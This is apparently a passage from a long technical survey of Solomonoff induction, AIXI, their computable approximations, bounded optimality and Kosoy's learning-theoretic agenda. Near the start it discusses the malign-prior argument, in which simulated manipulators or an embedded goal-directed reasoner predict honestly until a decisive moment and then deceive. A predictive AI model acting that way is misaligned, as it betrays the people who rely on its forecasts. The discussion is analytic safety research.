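In a review of Xu's post, Wentworth argued that Solomonoff induction's learning guarantee prevents manipulators from keeping their influence in any world that a program can generate. If people give the predictor enough data before they rely on it, the manipulators have to predict honestly or lose their weight, though nobody can calculate how much data is enough. The guarantee fails when the world depends on the predictions or contains another Solomonoff predictor. Wentworth attributed the problem to these conditions and expected a good theory of embedded agents to resolve it.

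Christiano answered that manipulators need only an important decision on which nobody can give the predictor feedback in time, and a way to recognize it. The loss bound doesn't prevent this, as the numbers in the table show. Suppose the mixture contains only the honest program, with 800 bits, and the beings' program, with 560. While both are correct, the beings' program has nearly all the weight, and the predictor's total loss is about 560 bits. When the beings then lie, the predictor gives the true symbol a probability of about 2⁻²⁴⁰, which adds a loss of 240 bits and brings the total to the 800 bits that the bound allows.

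Once the beings' program has made its false prediction, the data rule it out and the predictor is reliable. That is enough for forecasting the weather, but not if somebody has already acted on the false prediction in a way they can't undo, such as by running an AI that the beings designed.

### The argument without Solomonoff induction

David Matolcsi thought that talk of Solomonoff induction had mostly caused confusion. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagined that humanity has a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory. The government asks the Oracle how likely the President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if humanity fights, and how likely if it gives in.

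Fighting has the better prospects by any ordinary calculation. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at a single important moment takes little computation, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for each real one. Such simulations are probably meant to influence real Oracles. The Oracle also estimates that, among civilizations able to run them, the neighbours' values are more common than human ones. So it expects the simulators to show it a satisfied President if humanity gives in, and it answers accordingly.

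Matolcsi blamed this partly on a difference in viewpoint. The Oracle has reason to think it is being simulated, while a farmer in the lost territory has much less. A bigger mistake, in his view, was to ask for probabilities when the government cared about expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, but the real decision affects a billion times as much. The chance that any given decision is real is only about one in a million, yet real decisions account for 99.9% of the total effect. Someone who cares about the total effect should therefore act almost as if the decision were real.

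In the original argument, the beings' simulation has a high weight because it is easy to describe, while in Matolcsi's version, simulations matter because there are so many of them. He considered the two arguments otherwise the same and admitted that probably neither matters in practice, at least for some time.

Kosoy also thought that the problem did not depend on Solomonoff induction. In her review of Xu's post, she wrote that it requires a predictor that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses about its own inputs and outputs (as a Cartesian agent does), and can reason well about what other universes contain. Such a predictor has to explain why it receives its particular observations and not someone else's, and being the target of a simulation would explain that. She expected any sufficiently powerful Cartesian AI to be vulnerable, including one based on neural networks.

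A commenter asked why a capable AI wouldn't notice the trap when Kosoy had. Kosoy answered that simulators have a reason to target a powerful AI but little reason to target a person, so the AI could reason correctly and still reach a different conclusion from hers.

### Where the predictor is running

Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument. He thought that if correct reasoning leads us to think we may be in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously, and nobody has attacked the predictor. He partly changed his mind in April 2025 after conversations with Kosoy, Demski, Garrabrant and especially Eisenstat. Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that the universal prior doesn't account for the need for something to compute the predictions. It gives no special weight to observations that come from a robot's sensor or a brain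 rather than from inside a star. People know that anything making inferences about our universe is part of it, so they wouldn't think the source of these observations needs explaining. The honest program needs extra bits to specify that source, while beings who care only about decision-makers get most of that information without those bits.

This traces the fault to one feature of the ideal but doesn't show that the fault is large enough to matter. According to Wyeth, the beings' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and provide a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes. They might also have to coordinate with rival manipulators whom they couldn't simulate exactly.

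Running many simulations probably doesn't give a civilization much more influence over the universal prior. Wei Dai had argued that a civilization running a trillion simulations of our world would outweigh the real one, because each simulation takes about as many bits to specify as the real world does. Wyeth denied that the civilization gains a factor of a trillion, because if the simulations are alike, specifying which one a program should read takes about 40 bits, and this reduces the weight of each one by the same factor. Overall, he guessed that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

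### Limits on length and running time

Some of the dispute disappears if the predictor has finite resources. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed giving equal weight to every program of some fixed length that stops within a time limit. This predictor is computable, though still far too slow to run if the limits are large. A version of the loss bound still holds for programs that fit within the limits, and the predictor depends only weakly on the choice of universal machine.

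A time limit excludes a program that has to evolve a civilization and then simulate other universes. Another commenter objected that it would usually exclude a full simulation of our own universe too. That simulation is the honest hypothesis in Christiano's argument, and without it the predictor has to rely on shortcuts. The objector thought the best shortcut might be an efficient reasoner with its own goals, which could predict well for years and save its errors for a moment when they would serve those goals. The error bound permits this for the same reason as before. The objector offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of why such bounds would rule it out.

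The first commenter replied that people do science with approximations too, so a predictor doesn't need a full simulation of the universe. He also doubted that a general reasoner would dominate the mixture, because a program that finds and runs a second program is almost never shorter than the second program alone.

Xu considered a softer limit, the speed prior, which adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of running time. This penalty would put slow civilizations at a disadvantage but might still favour a universe where intelligent life appears quickly.

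### Telling an artefact from a real difficulty

The dispute suggests testing any difficulty found by unbounded analysis with three questions. Does it remain if a different algorithm replaces the ideal one? Does it remain under limits on program length and running time? Can people avoid it by not using this predictor?

The malign prior does poorly on the last question, as Wentworth pointed out when Demski raised it against his rule. Christiano himself agreed that the problem was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He thought a system that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its resources badly, since it could have used them to become that smart. Kosoy disagreed, because the system might only reason about the beings in the hypothesis without running them. Charlie Steiner titled a 2022 post listed on LessWrong "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not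 a big deal."

Resource limits rule out a predictor that simulates whole civilisations, but not one that contains a compact reasoner with its own goals. Changing the algorithm helps if the new one doesn't treat its own viewpoint as something to explain. Kosoy says her theory, which is of this kind, removes the manipulators' huge advantage in simplicity but not the manipulators themselves. The claim about simulated civilisations therefore seems to be largely an artefact of the idealisation. A predictor could still contain, or reason about, an agent that predicts well until an error would serve its goals.

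Some other problems do not depend on the idealisation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to any method that infers preferences from behaviour alone, whether or not data and computation are limited, and the vault problem already assumes limited computing power. The Löbian obstacle is more like the malign prior, because replacing proof with probability removes it. Much of the difficulty of trusting a successor remains even then.

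The test can mislead in both directions. A difficulty may persist under every algorithm that people have tried but disappear under one that nobody has thought of. A resource limit may also hide a difficulty by excluding both the honest hypothesis and the dishonest one.

It is also sometimes unclear whether people can choose another predictor. Nobody has to use Solomonoff induction, but a developer who trains a neural network doesn't decide which hypotheses training will favour. According to Xu, Christiano used roughly the same argument to claim that the implicit prior of neural networks is also likely to generalize catastrophically. That claim depends on which solutions training finds, so counting the bits in simulated universes can't settle it.

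## Whether real machines can approach the ideal

Solomonoff induction and AIXI can guide the design of real machines only if real machines can get closer to them. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proposed that for this to be possible, a model of a perfect agent must at least be limit computable. They thought a model that failed this test would be useless for practical research.

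### Answers that settle without a signal

A limit-computable quantity is one that a program's estimates eventually settle on, with no signal of when they have. Whether a given program halts is an example. A second program can run the first and output "never halts", then switch to "halts" if the first one stops. The output changes at most once and is eventually correct, but "never halts" may still be wrong after a trillion steps.

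Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, meaning that a computer can produce a series of estimates that converges to them. To estimate the universal prior of a string, the computer runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds a program's weight when its output starts with that string. This total can only rise towards the true value, but a prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall. Take the 8-bit and 12-bit programs from the earlier example, after the data 110. If the 12-bit program is fast and the 8-bit program is slow, at first only the 12-bit program has printed a fourth symbol, and the estimated probability that the next symbol is 1 is zero. When the 8-bit program prints its fourth symbol, the estimate jumps to 16/17. In the full definition, other programs are always still running, and a short one among them could cause another jump.

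AIXI as usually defined fails the test. One cause is ties between actions. If the left and right levers are worth exactly the same, the lever with the higher estimated value may keep changing as the estimates converge, so the program may never settle on one. It could pick either lever if it could detect the tie, but it has no reliable way to do so. Another difficulty is that when the agent's life has no fixed end, the usual definition considers only futures in which the agent survives forever. Working out which hypotheses keep producing observations forever is even harder than the halting problem.

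Leike and Hutter solved both problems by changing the definition. They settled for an agent whose expected reward is within a small amount ε of the best possible. Such an agent can keep its present choice unless another looks better by a set margin, so it eventually stops switching. They also calculated the value of an endless life one step at a time, which removes the condition of surviving forever. The resulting agent is limit computable for any ε above zero. If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, the tolerance of ε is enough by itself. (Their results leave open whether the exact version with a fixed lifetime is limit computable.)

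An ideal can pass this test and still be unusable, because a machine that has to act can't wait for its estimates to settle. Sterkenburg points out that somebody has to decide when to use the current estimate. A program that made this decision would turn the whole system into an ordinary computable predictor, which isn't guaranteed to learn every computable pattern. If no program can make the decision, the ideal isn't really attainable.

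### The pattern that every program misses

The guarantee fails because a spoiler program can run the predictor and always print the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability, so the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol forever. Adding the spoiler to the predictor's hypotheses doesn't help, because this creates a new predictor with a spoiler of its own. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the spoiler argument in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction.

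Accepting every limit-computable predictor, including Solomonoff's, as a legitimate method does not yield a best one either, as Sterkenburg explains. A spoiler that can consult an oracle for the halting problem defeats any limit-computable predictor, and similar arguments work at every higher level of computability.

Putnam's argument doesn't imply that real predictors do badly on ordinary data. Producing the spoiler's sequence requires running the predictor, which ordinary sources of data, such as the weather, don't do. The argument matters more for a machine whose environment contains copies of itself, or people who can consult a copy before they act.

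### Neth's dilemma

Putnam's result also weakens a common defence of Solomonoff induction against the charge that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate. Translating between two universal machines takes a fixed number of bits, so each machine's prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other's gives it. The two priors therefore assign probability zero to the same events. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, each prior then assigns probability 1 to their predictions converging as both are updated on the same data. Defenders answer a separate complaint, that no machine can compute the prior, by saying that machines can use computable approximations.

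As Sterkenburg reports, the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that nobody can consistently give both replies. Let A and B be two computable approximations. By Putnam's argument, there is a computable sequence that A never learns, but B may have the program for it among its hypotheses. If both are then given that sequence, B comes to predict it almost with certainty, while A never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 50%, so more data will not make their predictions converge.

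A and B could come from different universal machines, or from the same machine with different rules for cutting off the search, so agreeing on one natural machine wouldn't be enough. A theorist could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible. Those approximations would converge, but they would all rule out some of the same computable patterns before receiving any data, which Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid.

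Everything a physical machine does depends on the numbers it has computed. It is therefore hard to see how its real beliefs could be the exact prior, with the approximation only an aid to calculation, as a defender might claim. So a theorist has to give up either universality or usability. The usable approximation loses only a guarantee, though, and two approximations could still agree about all the data they ever receive.

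### Solomonoff induction as a gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his method could be a "gold standard" for induction systems even though nobody can compute it. Philosophers similarly describe a perfectly rational thinker whom real people can only imitate. Limiting running time and program length makes the method computable, and this version approaches the original as the limits grow. On this view, machine learning moves towards Solomonoff induction as its resources increase.

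Sterkenburg doubts that this describes anything. For any computable predictor, however bad, someone can design a universal machine that, within suitable limits, runs only that predictor. Every learning method in history therefore counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some machine. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes this claim about language models in its title. The claim is informative only if it also specifies the machine and how close the approximation is.

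Sterkenburg finds the ideal equally weak as advice. A developer can't use it to decide which of the infinitely many universal priors to aim for, or which of two approximations will predict better next year. In the theory, the merit of every universal prior is its universal reliability, which no approximation has. That leaves little more than the suggestion to include as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks developers would do better to ask which assumptions are built into their learning method and which data those assumptions suit.

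This is a serious objection to using the ideal as a design target. It is a weaker objection to unbounded analysis, where a researcher studies the ideal to find out what prediction alone can't provide. The diamond maker's programmer, for example, would have the same trouble finding carbon in a program whichever universal machine they used.

### The price of trying every program

Theorists have known for decades how to build computable versions of the ideals, and how much they cost. Leonid Levin's universal search works on any problem whose answers a machine can check, such as finding a proof. It runs all programs side by side, gives a program of ℓ bits a share of about 2^(−ℓ) of the running time, and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the resulting bound:

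time for universal search ≤ 2^(ℓ(A)) × time for A,

where A is the best program for the task and ℓ(A) is its length in bits. The factor stays the same however large the problem gets, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant.

Suppose the best program is 100 bits long, about as much as 12 characters of text, and solves the problem in a microsecond. Universal search could take 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.27 × 10³⁰) times as long, or 1.27 × 10²⁴ seconds. That is 40 quadrillion years, about three million times the age of the universe. If the program were only 20 bits long, the search would take about a second, but useful programs are seldom that short.

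Hutter's time-limited AIXI needs a similarly large amount of computation. It runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. The agent keeps only the programs whose estimates it can prove are never too high, and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate. By its own measure, it does at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose estimates can be proved in this way, but each cycle takes about t × 2^l steps. With programs of 100 bits and a billion steps each, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

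Practical versions save time by dropping most of the hypotheses. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built an agent that learned to play simple games. They gave up universality so that it could run, replacing the set of all programs with models that predict from a limited number of recent symbols. The agent also sampled possible futures instead of examining them all.

Learning can also shorten the search. Solomonoff noticed that experience lets a solver describe useful programs more briefly, for instance by reusing parts of old solutions. If past data cut the description of the 100-bit program to 30 bits, the search would take at most 18 minutes instead of 40 quadrillion years. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest possible speed-up is 2 to the power of the number of bits that the data and the solution share, which is 70 bits in this example.

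They also prove that a solver with no penalty for taking time doesn't need to learn anything to solve problems with checkable answers, because it can find every answer by brute force. A researcher who assumes unlimited computation therefore has no reason to ask what shortcuts a real system will learn to save time, or whether they are safe.

### Networks trained to be universal

A developer can do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network. The developer picks a source of data at random, lets it generate a sequence, trains the network to predict each symbol from the ones before it, and repeats this with many sources. The network with the lowest possible average loss makes the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture of the sources, weighted by how often the developer picks them. If the sources are random programs, weighted by length in favor of shorter ones, that mixture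 is Solomonoff's predictor.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on program length, running time and output, and trained several kinds of neural network on the results. The networks included Transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the team also drew programs from a less even distribution, which produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that the prior is still universal under this distribution, although it belongs to a different machine.

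Success can be measured exactly on simpler sources, where each symbol depends on a varying number of recent ones, because a known algorithm gives the best possible predictions. Across 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM predicted as well as that algorithm. Larger networks did better, and large Transformers trained on the random programs could apply what they had learned to other tasks.

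The evidence for universality is weaker. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the training would converge on the universal predictor if the network could represent it and the training could find it, but they called both assumptions unrealistic. On sequences longer than those in training, their Transformers often did worse than every other kind of network tested. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the cause may be how the Transformers encoded positions, since their training included none beyond 256. Such a fault might be easy to fix, but it shows that a network can predict very well at the lengths it was trained on and still be far from the ideal.

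Universal predictors should also cope with unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw text, images or sound, and on combinations of these. The networks learned to compress several kinds of data well, but they generally did poorly on kinds missing from their training data. Large language models do better on unfamiliar kinds.

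### A built-in preference for simple functions

Other researchers have looked for a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior in networks not trained to imitate it. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The team gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

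A given simple function turned up far more often than a given complicated one. A function's probability fell roughly by half for each extra bit of complexity, which the team measured by how well a standard compression method could shorten the function's list of answers. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. By contrast, a function chosen at random from the whole list would almost certainly be complicated.

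Mingard and colleagues tested whether this preference helps networks learn by varying its strength. In one type of network, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the preference. They trained strong- and weak-preference versions until the networks answered 64 of the inputs correctly, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit all the training answers, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test. Over 1,000 random starts, networks with the weaker preference made significantly more mistakes when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did poorly when it was very complicated.

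Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the enormous number of complicated ones. Because the team changed the preference and performance changed with it, the experiment is better evidence than a correlation. It covers only small networks and tiny tasks, though, and the preference helps only where the correct answers are simple. All learners do equally badly when their performance is averaged over all possible functions.

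Sterkenburg objects to treating this preference as a version of Solomonoff's. The experiment shows a preference for functions that one popular compression method can shorten. Every predictor corresponds to some compression method, so it prefers what is simple by some standard. He considers the finding interesting and possibly significant as the discovery of a particular assumption that suits much real data.

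*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a related objection. Ordinary compressors exploit statistical regularities such as repetition, whereas Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to shorter programs, whatever they compute. For example, a short program can print the first million digits of pi, but an ordinary compressor finds no pattern in them beyond the fact that they are digits. A language model with low loss may have learned some real algorithms, but its low loss doesn't show that it weights hypotheses by program length.

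*Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* uses a measure closer to program length. It reports that networks whose weights have only two possible values became simpler by this measure as they learned to recognize handwritten digits. The experiment included 200 training runs for each network size. But the simplicity of the trained weights doesn't establish that the network compares hypotheses as Solomonoff's predictor would.

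### The gap between AIXI and current systems

In the June 2026 report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues say that a significant gap separates AIXI from current practice. Some programs approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but they remain impractical, and the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains. The report compares the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine. It also accepts that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. This concession is somewhat more credible because Hutter and Shane Legg, two of the theory's main developers, co-wrote the report.

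Genewein and colleagues see a possible route from current methods towards the ideal. Pretraining on a huge range of text can be viewed as universal compression with limited resources. Recent theoretical work suggests that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and developers could add search and planning to it. Nobody knows how far today's agents already do this. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as clear weaknesses of current models, and say their arguments for this route are neither complete nor conclusive.

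They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model. AIXI is a method of learning, so it is fairer to compare it with a network design and its training procedure, or to compare the finished model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. Even then, a specialized method may outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to do better only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks.

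Their answer to the choice of universal machine is to train on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This may work well in practice, but they in effect concede much of Sterkenburg's point, since whoever decides which sources are interesting is choosing the system's assumptions.

### Whether safety guarantees survive approximation

A proof that an ideal predictor or agent is safe doesn't automatically extend to a machine that approximates it, because the approximation is a different program. But an impossibility result for all programs, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's on inferring preferences from behaviour, also applies to approximations.

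A version of AIXI whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible can still fail completely in some environments, because expected reward is an average over every environment the agent considers possible, including ones that don't exist. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. If the agent gives an environment a probability of 0.5%, it can lose all its reward there through an early, irreversible mistake, and this lowers its expected reward by at most 0.005.

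Li and Teng (2026) calculated the size of this problem for prediction in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They measured an approximation by η, the expected total number of extra bits it loses when the data come from the ideal predictor's own mixture of sources. The approximation's extra squared error is at most 0.69η when averaged over all sources according to the prior. For a single source with prior probability w, however, the extra error can be on the order of η/w. Under the universal prior, this is about η × 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the source.

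Their proof constructs a predictor that fails in one rare situation:

1. Choose an opening sequence to which the ideal predictor gives a small probability q.
2. Copy the ideal predictor everywhere else, but after this opening replace the next N predictions with coin tosses.
3. Each replacement costs at most one bit, and the opening occurs with probability q, so the average cost is at most qN.
4. Set N to η/q. The average cost is then no more than η, but a source that always begins with this opening gets N useless predictions.

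With η = 0.01 and q = 2⁻⁴⁰, N is about 11 billion. An approximation that is almost perfect on average can therefore guess at random 11 billion times in a row in a world whose program is only about 40 bits long. The ideal predictor's total squared error in such a world would be less than 28.

A single confident error can raise the average loss even less. If the ideal predictor is nearly certain of the next symbol after that opening, and the approximation gives that symbol a probability of one in a million, the average loss rises by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ bits. No developer would notice an increase that small in a loss curve. The manipulators in Christiano's argument would need an error like this at one important moment, but an ordinary gap in training could also produce one.

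The choice of universal machine also matters more for approximations. Li and Teng show that a guarantee for an approximation trained with one machine still holds on average for another, but with η multiplied by as much as 4^c, where c is the maximum number of bits needed to translate between the two machines. For a 100-bit translator, this factor can reach about 10⁶⁰, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. Nobody can measure η for a language model, because nobody knows how well the ideal would have predicted the same data.

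Their results suggest that developers can partly remedy this by devoting a fixed share of training to a family of rare but important situations. The bound on the average error across that family then depends on this share instead of on how rare the situations naturally are. A share of 1% limits the effect of η to roughly 100 times its size, when it might otherwise have been a trillion times. But developers can do this only for situations they have thought of, and a low average error doesn't rule out a failure in one of them.

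## Theories that start from limited resources

An approximation of an ideal agent can lose the guarantees that made the ideal worth studying, so some researchers build resource limits into their definition of a good agent. They ask how well a particular machine could possibly do.

### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argued that AI research had adopted the wrong standard of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, but choosing an action takes time, so such an agent can exist only in trivial environments. Researchers had settled for programs that eventually work out which action would have been right when they started. A chess program of this kind ignores the clock, so it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move and lose on time under tournament rules.

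Russell and Subramanian proposed choosing the best program instead of the best action. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program does better on the same machine in the same environment:

best program = arg max over l of V(l, M, E),

where l is any program that machine M can run, and V is the utility of what happens when M runs l in environment E. Thinking time needs no separate treatment, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. This standard is always attainable. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

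They proved results for simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A procedure that doesn't finish in time scores zero. The qualities and running times below are theirs, and the last two columns multiply each quality by the chance of finishing.

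| Procedure | Quality of answer | Running time | Expected value | Expected value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Careful | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The careful procedure is best when there is no time pressure. When time matters, it is still best on the faster machine, but the medium procedure beats it on the original machine. Someone who ignored running time would choose the careful procedure on both machines, which would be a mistake on the original one.

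Limited resources can also change whether players should cooperate. Suppose two players with unlimited resources repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first, which means they always defect at equilibrium. Now suppose each player is a machine whose number of internal states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds. Neyman showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium then exists, in which both players do better than they would with unlimited reasoning power.

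### Why the amount of computation matters

Computability theory studies whether any program could solve a problem, while complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed grow with the size of the problem. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argued that complexity theory would prove more relevant to philosophy than computability theory.

Complexity theorists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. The fastest method Aaronson knew for the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this difference in running time.

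One of his examples concerns the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. People judge each other to be conscious after exchanging far fewer than 10²⁰ bits of information. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply that a particular person would give at each point. The table is finite, so a program that passes the test exists, although the table wouldn't fit in the observable universe. Knowing that such a program exists doesn't help anyone decide whether a real machine could pass. Christiano's goal inference problem assumes a similar table.

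Aaronson places the gap between polynomial and exponential time midway between two less useful distinctions. The difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on the details of the machine, while the difference between finite and infinite computation ignores things that matter, such as whether finding a solution is harder than checking one. Finding and checking are equally easy for an agent with unlimited computing power but not for a human supervisor, and many proposals for supervising AI depend on people being able to check work they couldn't have produced.

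The polynomial standard is also an idealisation. Aaronson concedes that an exponential method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on any problem people are likely to meet. Complexity theorists also can't prove most of what they believe. Nearly all of them assume that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. When they call a problem intractable, they usually mean that no efficient method is known and that finding one would overturn a widely held assumption.

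### Taking the limit last

A commenter on MIRI's 2015 post wanted theorists to start with finite computing power and treat the infinite case as the limit of larger and larger finite ones. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had handled infinity this way in probability theory.

The commenter's example was Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for $5 and promises an astronomical reward. Suppose an agent gives the stranger's story a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the promised reward is worth 10³⁰ dollars. Paying is then worth 10¹⁰ dollars on average, so an ideal agent pays. A finite agent might instead estimate the average by drawing a million possible outcomes at random according to its beliefs. The stranger would almost certainly not pay in any of them, so the agent would keep its money.

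The commenter thought the problem could be solved this way, but it returns as the number of samples grows without limit. Once the agent draws many more than 10²⁰ samples, the reward turns up often enough to dominate the average, and the agent pays. Still, researchers who start from finite agents can find the point at which the behaviour changes, which they can't do by analysing the ideal agent alone.

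The same commenter suggested safety theorems that refer to an agent's resources. For example, an agent might be designed to become less certain of its values as it gained speed and memory, and to act more cautiously until it received further training. A theorem would then bound how quickly this happened. Nobody could state such a theorem about an agent whose resources were infinite from the start.

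### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Vanessa Kosoy's programme aims at a general mathematical theory of agents, which researchers could use to prove that a particular AI design is aligned under stated assumptions. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said that the programme starts from AIXI and classical reinforcement learning theory and looks for what they are missing. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* puts computational limits first on its list of problems, ahead of others such as how an agent can value things it doesn't observe.

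Agents that limit the running time of AIXI's hypotheses, such as Hutter's time-limited version, are typically still too slow to use. Some known priors let a program approach the best possible expected reward in polynomial time, but they usually cover environments with a small number of states, in which the next state depends only on the present one and the agent's action. Most of these priors don't assign higher probability to simpler hypotheses, and they can't describe anything as complicated as the real world, where even 20 objects with 10 possible conditions each have 10²⁰ combined states.

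These tractable priors also exclude traps, which are irreversible mistakes like pulling the lever that ended all of AIXI's rewards. A theory that assumes there are no traps can't cover irreversible harm, which is much of what people fear from advanced AI.

Adding traps makes planning much harder, because any experiment may be the agent's last. Kosoy reports that even approximating the best plan is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This is true even when the agent has only a few hypotheses, none of which involves chance. AIXI can still find its best plan because it has unlimited computation. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Kosoy thinks researchers may still find algorithms that guarantee some fraction of the best result.

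She outlines one way to handle traps, called the expanding safety envelope. The agent begins with actions its designers know to be safe. Exploring those may reveal that further actions are safe, and exploring the new ones may reveal more. Theorists would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could discover to be safe this way, so it wouldn't be penalized for avoiding a lever that nobody could test safely.

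Limited computation also undermines the usual guarantee of learning, which assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. A limited learner can generally use only hypotheses simple enough for it to simulate and plan with, so the real world isn't among them. Learning theorists call this situation *nonrealizable* and have a rich theory of it for prediction, but they understand it much less well for agents that act.

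Kosoy's main response is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Formally, each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. For example, a hypothesis might be that the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever pays between 0 and 10 according to some unknown rule. An agent could learn this without a model of the right lever. It would then choose the left lever, even if the right one paid 9 almost every time, unless it also had a hypothesis that described this pattern.

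Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that a version of Solomonoff induction also learns to predict the computable part of a sequence when the whole sequence is uncomputable. If every second symbol is a 1 and no program can generate the others, the predictor still learns to expect the 1s. Kosoy wants to extend this result to predictors with limited memory and to agents.

Some difficulties on her list remain however much computing power an agent has. Suppose an agent earns rewards only after typing a 20-bit password, and a wrong attempt sends it back to the beginning. This environment has no traps and a short description, and an agent that knew the password could type it in 20 steps. But an agent without the password needs about half a million attempts on average to find it. So an agent isn't guaranteed to learn fast just because its environment is simple and it can move around in it quickly.

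Most importantly, the programme still lacks a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world and lets an agent plan in polynomial time. Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning already uses such a prior. She told Petillo that theorists can prove that, in some situations, one neural network cannot feasibly learn to imitate another, yet networks often succeed on real problems. The world presumably has some property that makes it learnable, but nobody has described that property mathematically. She leaves this question mostly to others, partly because academics already study it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable before it is safe.

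She also proposes *metacognitive agents*, which can run programs and learn from the results just as they learn from the outside world. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so an agent could learn about computation by trial and error, then use what it learned to plan more carefully where mistakes are permanent. Logical induction guarantees good beliefs about computations in the long run, but it doesn't provide a way to choose which programs are worth running or measure success by the agent's goals.

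The programme has made progress since 2023. Kosoy had hoped to adapt a standard measure of how hard an environment is to learn, and a later note reports that she and her collaborators achieved something better, an infra-Bayesian version of decision-estimation theory. This result improves the mathematics of learning from partial hypotheses but doesn't supply the missing prior. In 2023 she wrote that most of the work was still ahead. She told Petillo that she expected AI to take multiple decades to become an existential danger. If it happens much sooner, the programme will be short of time.

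### Debate between unlimited AI systems

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and its history shows how adding limits can change a result. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. For example, if one system, Alice, recommends a holiday in Alaska, the other, Bob, might reply that Bali is warmer. Alice answers that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob says that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow only this one line of argument, because each debater picks the strongest reply available.

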